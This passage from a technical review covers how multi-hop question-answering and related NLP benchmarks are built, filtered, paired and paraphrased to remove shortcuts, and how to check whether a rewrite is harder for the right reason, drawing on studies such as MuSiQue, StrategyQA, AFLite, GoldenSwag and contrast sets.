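The question about Mahmoud Mirza shows how joining two reasonable questions can create an unclear one. The first asks for his father, and the second asks for a child of that father. Ahmad Shah Qajar is a fair answer to the second question alone, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of that father, so he fits the combined question too. All nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza" and were scored as wrong. Disconnection filtering is unlikely to catch this defect because the second question does depend on the first, and a model can't identify the child when the father's name is hidden.

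The full version of the last question in the table describes the people as those from whom the Ajuran Empire's new coins proclaimed independence, and the boundary as the one between Thailand and the country where Vat Yotkeo is located. A patient reader can work out each description separately, but expelling people from a natural boundary makes little sense, and the recorded answer doesn't clarify the question.

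Tao and colleagues looked for defects only among questions that most models had failed, and defective questions are more likely than others to be in that group, so seven out of 80 isn't an estimate of MuSiQue's defect rate. They could also have missed defects in questions that models answered correctly, since a model may give the expected answer to a question that has several answers. They didn't set out to judge whether the questions were interesting.

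Rewritten questions can keep these defects. REALHOP replaces the names but keeps the relations, so a question about the child of somebody's father would still lead back to the person it starts with. BNR wouldn't reveal this, because it excludes questions that a model gets wrong with the full context. A builder should check the original questions by hand before rewriting them, starting with the ones that nearly every model fails.

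### Questions that people write from scratch

The question about Aristotle comes from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions by Geva and colleagues. They gave each worker a single Wikipedia term, such as "silk", rather than paragraphs to combine. The term came with a short description and the answer the question should have. The worker thought of a question and listed the facts needed to answer it. Other workers then broke the question into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs for each step.

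Geva and colleagues tested each question on models as workers submitted it. They rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second group did. They kept retraining the second group on the accepted questions so that workers couldn't rely on one pattern for long. This filter rejected more than half of the questions.

Most of the questions were clear and required inference. Two experts reviewed 100 questions and judged that 95.5% needed more than one step and 81% needed steps that the wording doesn't spell out. In another sample of 100, experts agreed with the recorded answer 94% of the time and disagreed 2% of the time. The remaining questions were ambiguous, or the experts could find no definite answer. When the researchers answered 100 questions themselves with access to Wikipedia, they got 87% right. They missed 10% because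 they struggled to find the evidence and 3% because the question was ambiguous.

In StrategyQA, a reader does not always need one fact to find the next. The two dates in the question about Aristotle can be looked up in either order, and both are needed only for the final comparison. Other questions do form a chain. To answer whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, a reader must first find the type of battery to know which material's melting point to look up. A builder who wants every fact to determine the next one would have to exclude many of StrategyQA's best questions.

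Questions written by people aren't always interesting either. "Can Larry King's ex-wives form a water polo team?" is understandable and requires some inference, but it reads like a puzzle written to meet the task's requirements. Geva and colleagues say that the skills in their sample may occur less often in a "natural" distribution of questions.

StrategyQA marks the evidence for each step, so a researcher could in principle rewrite it with the methods described earlier. The results would be harder to interpret, though, because its questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that guesses after a passage is removed will still be right about half the time, so many deletions will look harmless even if the passage was necessary.

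### A newer set with annotated steps

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead made the combinations more elaborate in *Omanic*. They took answers to two-step MuSiQue questions, looked up further facts about those answers in a large database, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compose four-step questions, each of which had to include at least one calculation step. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting 1,172 candidates, of which 967 became the test set.

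One question asks for a political party in the country where the playwright who wrote *Candida* was a citizen. The party must have been founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to choose a three-member committee from seven candidates. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, and there are 35 possible committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The question is understandable, has one answer and requires a calculation, but it fails on interest because committees have nothing to do with the age of an Irish party.

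In its multiple-choice form, the question may not even meet the requirement of dependence. The other options are the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so a model can tell that the country is Ireland without knowing who wrote *Candida*. Omanic's guidelines ask for wrong options from the same domain as the answer, which makes guessing harder but can also reveal an earlier step.

The students rated the test questions from 1 to 5 on several criteria, with averages of 4.53 for logical integrity, 4.41 for consistency of the facts, and 4.18 for how well the question hides its answer. The last criterion includes trying to answer without the intermediate steps, which is a direct human check of whether the question depends on them. These averages are bound to be high because they cover only the questions that passed the review. No criterion covers whether anybody would want the answer. The complexity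 criterion gives its top rating to questions that cross four or more fields, such as art history, geography, law and financial arithmetic, which probably rewards contrived combinations.

Omanic is still useful for locating errors, which is its stated purpose. Gu and colleagues also asked models each step separately. When a model got all four steps right but had to answer the full question without writing out its reasoning, it was correct only about 60% of the time on average. Writing out the reasoning raised this by 21.9 points. The models had the facts, so the failures came from combining them or from understanding the question.

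### Ratings of composed questions

Several studies have asked people to rate composed questions, mostly on clarity. For *Multi-hop Question Generation with Graph Convolutional Network* (2020), ten annotators rated 100 sets of questions for fluency, completeness and answerability, and judged whether each question was multi-hop. *Reasoning Circuits* (2022) used similar criteria, with one annotator and 150 questions for each method. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), three experts judged 84% of 50 questions about scientific documents to be answerable. The paper presents this as evidence that its questions aren't mostly ill-posed or artificial, but answerable questions can still be artificial, like the one about Irish parties.

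These studies are also small. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) criticizes earlier human evaluations for relying on a few unrepresentative participants and for not testing whether people can tell single-hop questions from multi-hop ones.

*HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing datasets using five language models as judges instead of people. The table shows the judges' average ratings for bridge questions, next to the single-paragraph model's scores from the MuSiQue study and the BNR figures from Tao and colleagues.

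| Dataset | Rated quality (1 to 5) | Judged to be multi-hop | Single-paragraph model (F1) | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.23 | 92.8% | 64.8 | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.04 | 92.8% | 60.1 | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 3.78 | 91.2% | 32.0 | 27.4% |

The dataset with the best defenses against shortcuts has the lowest rating for quality. This is weak evidence that enforcing dependence makes questions less natural, because the comparison covers only three datasets, which differ in many other ways. The ratings also combine several qualities, including conciseness and logical sophistication, so they don't measure naturalness alone. In a separate check, people's preferences between pairs of questions agreed with the judges' rankings 94% of the time.

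The judges rated over 90% of the questions in all three datasets as multi-hop, although a model that reads one paragraph at a time does twice as well on HotpotQA as on MuSiQue. Judging whether a question combines facts from two documents evidently doesn't reveal whether a model has to combine them to answer it. A benchmark builder therefore needs human ratings to check that the questions are meaningful, as well as tests on models to check that answering them requires combining the facts.

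None of these studies, including those behind MuSiQue, StrategyQA and Omanic, tests whether model rankings change with how meaningful raters find the questions. There is some reason to expect that rankings would change. When Trivedi and colleagues gave one of their models the correct breakdown of each MuSiQue question into steps, its F1 rose by 9.4 points, so part of the difficulty was understanding the question. Current models are probably much better at this, so the effect on their rankings could be small.

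A researcher could use an existing dataset to test whether the meaningfulness of questions affects how models rank. People who haven't seen the answers would rate whether they understand each question and whether they can imagine somebody asking it. The researcher would then match high-rated and low-rated questions by number of steps and topic, remove those with more than one valid answer, and rank the same models on each group. To rule out chance as the likely explanation, the two rankings would have to differ more than rankings on random halves of the same questions do.

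## Filtering, pairing and paraphrasing whole datasets

Most of the rewrites described so far require labels showing which passages support each answer, which many datasets lack. Without these labels, dataset builders can still filter out the items that are easiest to answer by a shortcut, pair each item with a near-copy that has a different answer, or paraphrase the wording while keeping the answer. Researchers developed much of this on related tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or answering questions about pictures, but the methods also apply to question answering.

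### Filtering with AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items whose labels a simple program can predict. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of sentences with a blank that a model has to fill with one of two options. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on several other datasets. One was SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI the procedure was as follows:

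1. Train a language model on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its text.
2. Pick 50,000 of the remaining items at random, train a linear classifier to predict their labels from those numbers, and let it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct. Only the rounds in which the classifier hadn't trained on the item count.
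4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75 or the dataset shrinks to a chosen minimum size.

An item that was held out in 50 of the 64 rounds and predicted correctly in 45 of them would score 0.9 and be a candidate for removal. The repetition matters because each removal changes which patterns remain. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items in one pass with a single model, the language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure and 92.6% on the original SNLI.

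The filter also shrank the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but that explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000. When RoBERTa was given only the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to do the task as intended, its score fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so 48.5% suggests that some cues remained.

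AFLite needs a fixed set of labels, so dataset builders can't apply it directly to questions with free-form answers. Le Bras and colleagues got around this for SQuAD by using a version where the task is to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer. RoBERTa scored over 90% on this version before filtering and 77.7% after.

### From HellaSwag to GoldenSwag

Builders can also filter out questions with visible defects. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) does this for the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. Each question gives the start of a short text and four possible endings. The correct ending comes from a video caption or a WikiHow article. An early language model generated the wrong endings, and HellaSwag's builders used an older form of adversarial filtering to select those that models of the time rated as plausible.

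Later models don't find them so plausible. Chizhov and colleagues removed the start of each text and found that, on average, 68% of models' choices stayed the same. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation questions for errors, then filtered them to make a smaller set called GoldenSwag:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Opening nonsensical or ungrammatical | 4,064 | 5,972 |
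| Correct ending nonsensical or ungrammatical | 191 | 5,781 |
| Wrong endings ungrammatical | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Labeled answer wrong, no good ending, or several good ones | 695 | 3,111 |
| Lengths of the endings too different | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models right without the opening | 1,076 | 1,525 |

Only the last filter targets the shortcut. Most of the others remove faulty questions, which is worth doing even if no model exploits the errors. But the filtering also changed what the benchmark covers. Video captions supplied 32.3% of the original questions but only 1.8% of those in GoldenSwag, which is based almost entirely on WikiHow instructions.

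On GoldenSwag, the smaller models scored below chance when they didn't see the opening. This is limited evidence that the shortcut is gone, because the researchers had removed the questions that these same models got right that way. A score below chance can also be a sign of another shortcut. If the ending that looks best without the opening is usually wrong, a model could learn to avoid it.

### What a filter throws away

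Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building test sets around a particular model's failures. Filtering this way can remove legitimate parts of the task because the model already handles them. Like closed-book filtering, it also ties the dataset to the model used.

Some of the items that AFLite removed from SNLI fit this description. In one, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles." The item is easy, but nothing is wrong with it. AFLite kept an item in which people throwing tomatoes at each other implies that they are having a food fight, which takes more inference. A test made only of such harder items would give little evidence of whether a model can handle the easy ones.

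Human accuracy also fell on the filtered SNLI, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items. AFLite may also raise the share of mislabeled items, since they are hard to predict and so tend to be kept.

Their results partly ease the worry about dependence on one model. After they filtered SNLI with RoBERTa's representations, the three models they tested ranked in the same order as before, with RoBERTa still ahead of the two older ones. Filtering with the representations of a much weaker model also made the dataset harder for RoBERTa, whose score fell to 78.9%, so the predictable items overlapped between models. Training RoBERTa on filtered data rather than a random sample of the same size also improved its scores on most parts of HANS and two other tests built to expose shortcuts, which suggests the filter hadn't just left noise.

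The history of HellaSwag supports the objection more strongly. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which builders filter a dataset against current models and larger models soon solve it. The first baselines scored 47% on HellaSwag, and a later model reached 93%. A filter can find shortcuts that nobody thought to look for, but its results soon go out of date. The score on the remaining items is also hard to interpret without a human score on the same items.

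### Training on the test set to find shortcuts

A common way to choose items for removal is to hide the part of the input that should be necessary and see which items a model can still answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this misses patterns a model could learn from the benchmark itself. VSI-Bench, for instance, asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model that hasn't seen the benchmark won't have learned this pattern, but one trained on similar data might have.

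In their test, they split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers from four parts, and score it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question is scored by a model that never trained on it. They then compare the average score with the same model's score before training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
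|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates, which leave regular patterns. MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, seems to have few patterns that this model could learn. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from prior knowledge. Benchmark builders need both tests because a benchmark can have either shortcut without the other.

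To reduce the patterns in VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 2,768 of 5,130. They then tested a model that had trained on similar questions:

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same share of questions at random left the average difference at 12.4, so the widening came from the choice of questions. An automatic version, which removed the highest-scoring questions in batches and retested after each batch, widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. Random removal is a useful control for any filter because it takes little work and shows how much of a change comes from the choice of items.

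Filtering skewed the set, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions on relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues didn't rerun their test on the filtered set, so new patterns may have replaced the old ones. Their language model and a simpler statistical program also flagged largely different questions, so the choice of probe mattered a good deal. Brown and colleagues suggest that a builder treat a high score as a warning and then decide whether to rewrite the question, vary the answers or accept the bias. This partly answers Bowman and Dahl's objection, because a flagged question doesn't have to be removed.

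The equivalent for text is to hide the passages and train on the questions and answers alone.

### Balanced pairs

Pairing keeps the original item and adds a second one that makes the shortcut fail. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) did this for VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and called the result VQA v2. People looked for a photograph that was similar to the original but changed the answer to the question. For the question "Who is wearing glasses?", one photograph might show a man wearing them and the other a woman.

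A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to both in a pair, so it can score at most 50% on individual items and zero on getting both right. One model trained on the original VQA got both right for 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers for 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it got both right for 17.7% and gave identical answers for 49.4%. So training on the pairs made the model use the photographs a little more.

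Some items have no usable partner. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), an earlier project with cartoon scenes, workers reported that they couldn't edit 2,137 scenes to reverse the answer with the clip art available. About a fifth of the items in the balanced test set had no partner. If items without partners differ systematically from the rest, a model may still benefit from a shortcut on them.

### Contrast sets

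*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to ten datasets, including several for reading comprehension. Researchers who knew a dataset well made small changes to its test items, usually changing the correct answer. An original item and its edited copies form a contrast set.

One example comes from MC-TACO, where a model judges whether a candidate answer to a question about time is likely:

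| | Original | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the passage says about Tom | "now a dissolute alcoholic" | "who keeps very healthy habits" |
| Question | How frequently does Tom drink? | How frequently does Tom drink? |
| Candidate answer | Every other night | Every other night |
| Correct label | Likely | Unlikely |

A model that doesn't use the passage and rates "every other night" as a reasonable frequency will label both the original and the edited copy "likely", which is right for the original and wrong for the copy. Gardner and colleagues therefore report consistency, which scores the original and its edited copies as a group.

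| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref (tracking who is who) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The edited items weren't much harder for people. On Quoref, the researchers scored 95.2 on the originals and 88.4 on copies someone else had edited. On three other datasets, the scores differed by three points or less.

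Low consistency can look worse than it is, because a model must get every item in a set right. On NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs, the model scored 76.4% on original items and 61.1% on edited ones, with about two edited items per set. If its errors were independent, it would get about 27% of sets completely right. The reported consistency was 30.1%, so on this dataset consistency adds little information beyond the two accuracy scores.

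Gardner and colleagues edited items without consulting a model, to avoid fitting them to one model's failures. This avoids much of Bowman and Dahl's objection, but the method depends on the editors thinking of the right changes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. A contrast set can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model that passes may still fail on a change that nobody made.

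### Paraphrase and WinoWhat

Paraphrasing changes an item's wording but keeps its answer. *WinoWhat* (2025) pairs each sentence in the WinoGrande validation set with a paraphrase. An invented item in the same style is "The statue didn't fit in the suitcase because the _ was too large," with "statue" and "suitcase" as the options. A paraphrase might be "The _ was too large, which is why the statue wouldn't go into the suitcase." The answer is still "statue", and choosing it requires the same knowledge about objects and containers.

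All the models tested scored lower on the paraphrases. *WinoWhat* found that memorization had little effect on WinoGrande scores, so the drop is probably not due to models having memorized the original sentences. The models may have relied on patterns in the original wording, or the paraphrases may be harder to read. Testing people on both versions would help to separate these explanations.

*WinoWhat* also labels items by the kind of common sense they require, because a model's average score can hide a weakness in one kind. Such labels are useful for any rewrite, since paraphrasing might affect some types of question more than others.

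In multi-hop questions, rewording may matter less than changing the facts, as it did for GPT-4 in the CofCA experiment.

### When a correlation counts as an artifact

All three approaches aim to remove misleading patterns, which raises the question of which patterns are misleading. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule. In a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label:

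$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

Here $y$ is a label and $x_i$ is a simple feature, such as whether a particular word is present. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in negative or sarcastic ones. A model that relies on the word may classify reviews quite well, but its score then reflects how reviewers tend to use the word rather than whether the model understands the sentence. Gardner and colleagues count every such correlation as an artifact, however natural it is.

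To detect one, they compare the share of items with the word that have a given label, $\hat{p}$, with the share expected by chance, $p_0$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word appears. Suppose a dataset has equally many "yes" and "no" answers, and the answer is "yes" for 60% of the questions with the word "ever". If there are 100 such questions, $z = 0.1/0.05 = 2$. If there are 1,000, $z$ is about 6.3. A builder who tests every word will find many values of 2 by chance. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, at a significance level of 1% and with a correction for the number of tests, $z$ has to exceed about 5. The lean toward "yes" is therefore undetectable in the smaller dataset and unmistakable in the larger one.

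A modest human bias is enough to produce it. Suppose question writers discard a fraction $r$ of the "no" questions that contain "ever" and keep all the "yes" questions. The share of "yes" among the remaining questions is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r},$$

which is 60% when $r$ is one third. Collecting more questions from the same writers doesn't help, because the share stays at 60% and only becomes easier to detect and to learn.

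Based on the same analysis, Gardner and colleagues advise editors to change the label about half the time. If every edit reverses the answer, a word that went with "yes" 60% of the time will go with "no" 60% of the time in the edited copies that still contain it. If half the edits reverse the answer, the word will go with each answer equally often. They checked two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, where the median rate of label changes per word was 43%, almost no words in the edited questions were still significantly associated with an answer. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited items had about as many artifacts as the originals. Scoring originals and edited copies together balances the words that editors keep, but not the words they add.

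The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which doesn't hold for real text, so the researchers present the rule as guidance.

They also applied the test to a subset of SNLI filtered by a method other than AFLite. That subset had far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size. This supports filtering, although they find it unsatisfying to discard a whole item because of one word.

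### Limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing single words removes some artifacts, but argue that it can't remove them all. They give a small dataset of film opinions in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so single words are perfectly balanced. A model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it will then get "not very good" wrong.

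The builder could also balance pairs of words by adding items in which each pair has the opposite label. But then nothing in the data would distinguish positive from negative, and no model could learn the task. The same happens in any dataset if the builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Some intermediate amount of balancing may be useful, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a builder would know how to find it.

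They also argue that some correlations are useful. A reader who is asked who the president of the United States is, with no further context, names the current one. If the conversation is about the first season of *The West Wing*, the right answer is Josiah Bartlet, but the reader still needs the first answer as a default. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A dataset with as many exceptions as ordinary cases would train a model to ignore these defaults.

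This argument is mostly about training data. The 2021 rule is easier to defend for a test set, which is meant to distinguish understanding from guessing by default. How far to balance a test depends on the skill it measures. A common-sense benchmark needs to keep ordinary defaults because knowing them is part of the skill, while a benchmark for reading several passages can remove them with little loss.

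### What each approach can reach

| | Filtering | Pairing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Which items remain | Adds a near-copy with a different answer | The wording, with the same answer |
| What it needs | A large dataset and models that can find predictable items | People or a program to make the change and supply the new answer | A writer or a model, and a check that the meaning is the same |
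| Shortcuts it reaches | Patterns the filtering model can learn, including ones nobody has named | Answers that ignore the part that changed | Reliance on exact wording, including memorized text |
| Shortcuts it misses | Patterns that model can't learn or that depend on hidden input | Answers that use only the part that changed | Cues that survive rewording, such as the type of answer |

A dataset can go through filtering, pairing and paraphrasing and still have questions that a model can answer from half the evidence. In the original context of the India question, India is the only country with an independence date. Suppose the model used for filtering can't guess the answer without the passages, so the question stays. To make the pair, a builder replaces the passage on India with one on Pakistan, which also became independent in 1947, and changes the answer to match. To make the paraphrase,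 the builder asks which nation won its independence in the year the Cold War started. A model that looks for the only country with an independence date gets all three versions right without using the passage on the Cold War.

A different pair would catch it. If both versions included the passage on Ghana and one of them moved the start of the Cold War to 1957, the answer would change from India to Ghana, and the model would have to use the date. But to make this pair, the builder would have to know that the Cold War passage is a supporting fact, and these methods were meant to work without that information.

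## Checking that a rewrite is harder for the right reason

Most of the rewrites described so far lower models' scores, but a drop doesn't prove that a shortcut has gone. Shuffling a benchmark's answer key would lower scores too. Scores also fall when a rewrite makes some labels wrong, tightens the scoring, obscures the text or lengthens the input. A check that excludes one of these explanations can leave the others open, so each explanation needs its own check.

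### Replacement evidence and wrong labels

The sufficiency transform labels a context insufficient whenever a supporting passage is missing. Suppose a distractor about the Truman Doctrine in the India question mentions that the Cold War began in 1947. After the builder deletes the Cold War passage, a careful reader can still find the year, so the "insufficient" label is wrong. Trivedi and colleagues tested how often HotpotQA's distractors can replace a supporting passage.

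For each question, researchers picked one distractor at random and made three pairs of paragraphs: the two supporting paragraphs, and the distractor with each of them. Crowd workers judged whether each pair was enough to answer the question. If they accepted both the original pair and a pair with the distractor, the distractor counted as a replacement for a supporting paragraph. This happened for 2 of the 115 questions on which the workers agreed. In one case, the question was which genre both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing, and the distractor, about a song that Diffie co-wrote, also called him a country artist.

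A single replacement can cost a careful reader all the credit for a question, because the reader will label a supposedly insufficient context sufficient. To estimate the total loss, Trivedi and colleagues gave each of the eight distractors an independent chance $p = 0.017$ of being a replacement:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k} \cdot \frac{1}{k+1} = 0.0628$$

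Here $k$ is the number of replacements in a context. The last factor allows for points the reader would have lost anyway. On the original question, the reader has to name the marked supporting paragraphs, and with $k$ replacements to choose from, it does so with probability $1/(k+1)$. The expected loss is 6.28 points, but XLNet's exact-match score fell by about 18, so Trivedi and colleagues concluded that wrong labels couldn't explain the drop.

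Two cases in 115 are too few to support that conclusion. The exact 95% interval for the replacement rate runs from 0.2% to 6.1%, and the same formula gives very different losses across that range:

| Replacement rate | Questions with a replacement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (lower end) | 2% | 1 point |
| 1.7% (observed) | 13% | 6 points |
| 6.1% (upper end) | 40% | 18 points |

If the error rate is at the upper end of the estimated range, wrong labels alone would lower a careful reader's score by as much as XLNet's fell. The best estimate leaves about two thirds of XLNet's drop unexplained, but the audit doesn't rule out that wrong labels caused all of it. If the researchers had checked 1,000 distractors and found the same error rate, the upper end would have been about 2.7%, and the careful reader's corresponding drop would have been just under 10 points.

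These figures also depend on several assumptions:

- **Independence.** Replacements may cluster in a few questions, such as those about a singer's genre, which many articles mention. Fewer questions would then have wrong labels, and the loss would be smaller.
- **The score.** If only the answer counts, a reader who relied on a replacement would still have been right on the original. The loss would then equal the middle column of the table, or 13 points at the observed rate.
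- **The reader.** The formula assumes that people label every other context correctly. But the students tested by Min and colleagues scored 82.06 F1 with a supporting paragraph missing, so readers might accept many contexts that the transform labels insufficient.
- **The model.** A model trained on the transformed data could match even the wrong labels if it had learned to detect deletions. Its loss needn't equal a reader's.

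A better argument against attributing the drop to wrong labels is that the older recurrent network lost more points than XLNet. Wrong labels can remove only points that a model would otherwise have earned, so on their own they should have lowered the weaker recurrent network's score less.

### Errors in rewrites by language models

The transform only deletes paragraphs, but a language model that rewrites a question or its answer can introduce many more errors. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied three earlier rewriting methods to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, which goes up to competition level. They then checked whether each new problem had a correct reference answer.

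| Method | GSM8K, correct answers | MATH, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% |

A model that solved every rewritten MATH problem could therefore be marked wrong on up to a fifth of them. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answers in the answer key also fell with difficulty, from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest. Someone who plotted a model's scores by level could mistake these errors for the model being weaker at hard problems.

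Zhou and colleagues' own method keeps a problem only if a program can prove its answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. All the answers it kept were correct, and people who audited 2,400 rewrites from the four methods agreed with the automatic results. But the method produced usable rewrites for only 59% of the MATH problems, and it failed more often on the harder ones. The proof also covers only a formal version of the problem, and a language model has to judge whether that version matches the wording. The method can't check most multi-hop questions because their answers depend on the meaning of ordinary text.

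Other studies report much lower error rates for rewrites meant to change only the wording. For *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), three annotators compared 480 disguised algorithm problems with their originals and rejected 20, or about 4%. Their instructions, a useful model for other audits, were to compare each rewrite only with its original, without solving the problem, and to reject it if they were unsure.

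*Brittlebench* (2026) used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered items and reports five failures, about 0.2%. On a sample that people also checked, GPT-5's labels differed from the human annotators' on 6% of items, so the true failure rate could be well above 0.2%.

An audit should sample each kind of edit separately, because an overall average can hide one faulty kind. In *RefusalBench* (2025), an expert reviewed ten items that had already passed automatic checks for each of 18 combinations of edit type and strength. Ten items are enough to expose a kind of edit that usually fails, but a kind that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of showing no failures. Even REALHOP's spot check of 100 questions could not rule out an error rate of about 7%.

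MMLU-Pro, a version of the multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU meant to be harder, shows how faulty answer options can be mistaken for difficulty. It adds wrong options written by language models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items with a supposedly wrong option that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", and a new "wrong" option is "does not change".

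If models chose at random between two such answers, the additional faulty items would account for about 6 of the 16 points. This estimate is rough because language models flagged the faulty options, and their judgments of writing errors agreed only moderately with people's. It still suggests that a sizable part of the added difficulty may be unrelated to knowledge or reasoning.

Making questions very easy can expose faulty items. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) altered multiple-choice items so that the right answer should have been obvious, then flagged those that models still got wrong. For a multi-hop question, a builder could supply only the supporting passages and the answers to the intermediate steps. If several strong models still give the same "wrong" answer, an error in the answer key is a likely cause.

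### Stricter scoring

Under the transform, a model gets credit for a question only if it labels every version correctly. This rule, like the one used with contrast sets, can lower scores even if the items are no harder.

To measure this effect, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each HotpotQA question and removed one random distractor paragraph from each. Every copy kept both supporting paragraphs, so the evidence needed to answer the question was unchanged. XLNet got credit only if it gave the right answer and the right supporting facts on all three copies. Its exact-match score barely fell, so it mostly got the same questions right each time. Requiring three correct outputs therefore can't explain the much larger drop on the transformed dataset.

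The control doesn't test whether sufficiency labeling is itself difficult. The copies required three familiar outputs, while the transformed dataset required a new kind of judgment. A model might connect facts well and still be poor at recognizing when a fact is missing.

A benchmark builder could test whether the difficulty comes from connecting facts by using single-hop questions and pairing a context that contains the answer with one that doesn't. If the grouped score fell as much on these as on multi-hop questions, the difficulty would come from the labeling.

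### Longer inputs and longer answers

Many rewrites add competing paths, false chains or padding, and the extra text makes the relevant passages harder to find. A builder can measure this effect separately by adding the same amount of neutral text to the original questions. Control deletion is the equivalent check for probe instances.

Rewrites can also lengthen the model's answer. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared models on 200 GSM8K problems and two paraphrases of each. The first run limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off 11% to 41% of them, depending on the model. With a 768-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the original problems rose from 71% to 93%.

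In the three models whose cut-off rates were compared by version, the length limit cut off answers to the paraphrases slightly more often than answers to the originals (25.8% versus 24.5% for one model). The difference was small because the paraphrases kept the same reasoning steps. REALHOP splits some relations into two premises, so its questions could require noticeably longer answers, and a tight limit would then lower scores on the rewrite because of answer length.

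Changes in length are easy to report. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that paraphrasing raised the average length from 39.5 to 40.9 words in one condition, and that people judged 56 of 60 pairs equivalent in meaning and the other four only slightly different. Neither length nor changed meaning is therefore likely to explain a large drop in performance.

### Unclear or altered wording

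Unclear writing can lower scores even when the answer key is right. Across the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues examined, models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing flaws and 83% on the rest. But as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out, items grouped this way may also differ in content and difficulty. Repairing the flawed items and retesting the same models would better show whether the flaws lower scores.

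Repaired items also need checking. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix flawed items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the researchers' detector found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the repaired items.

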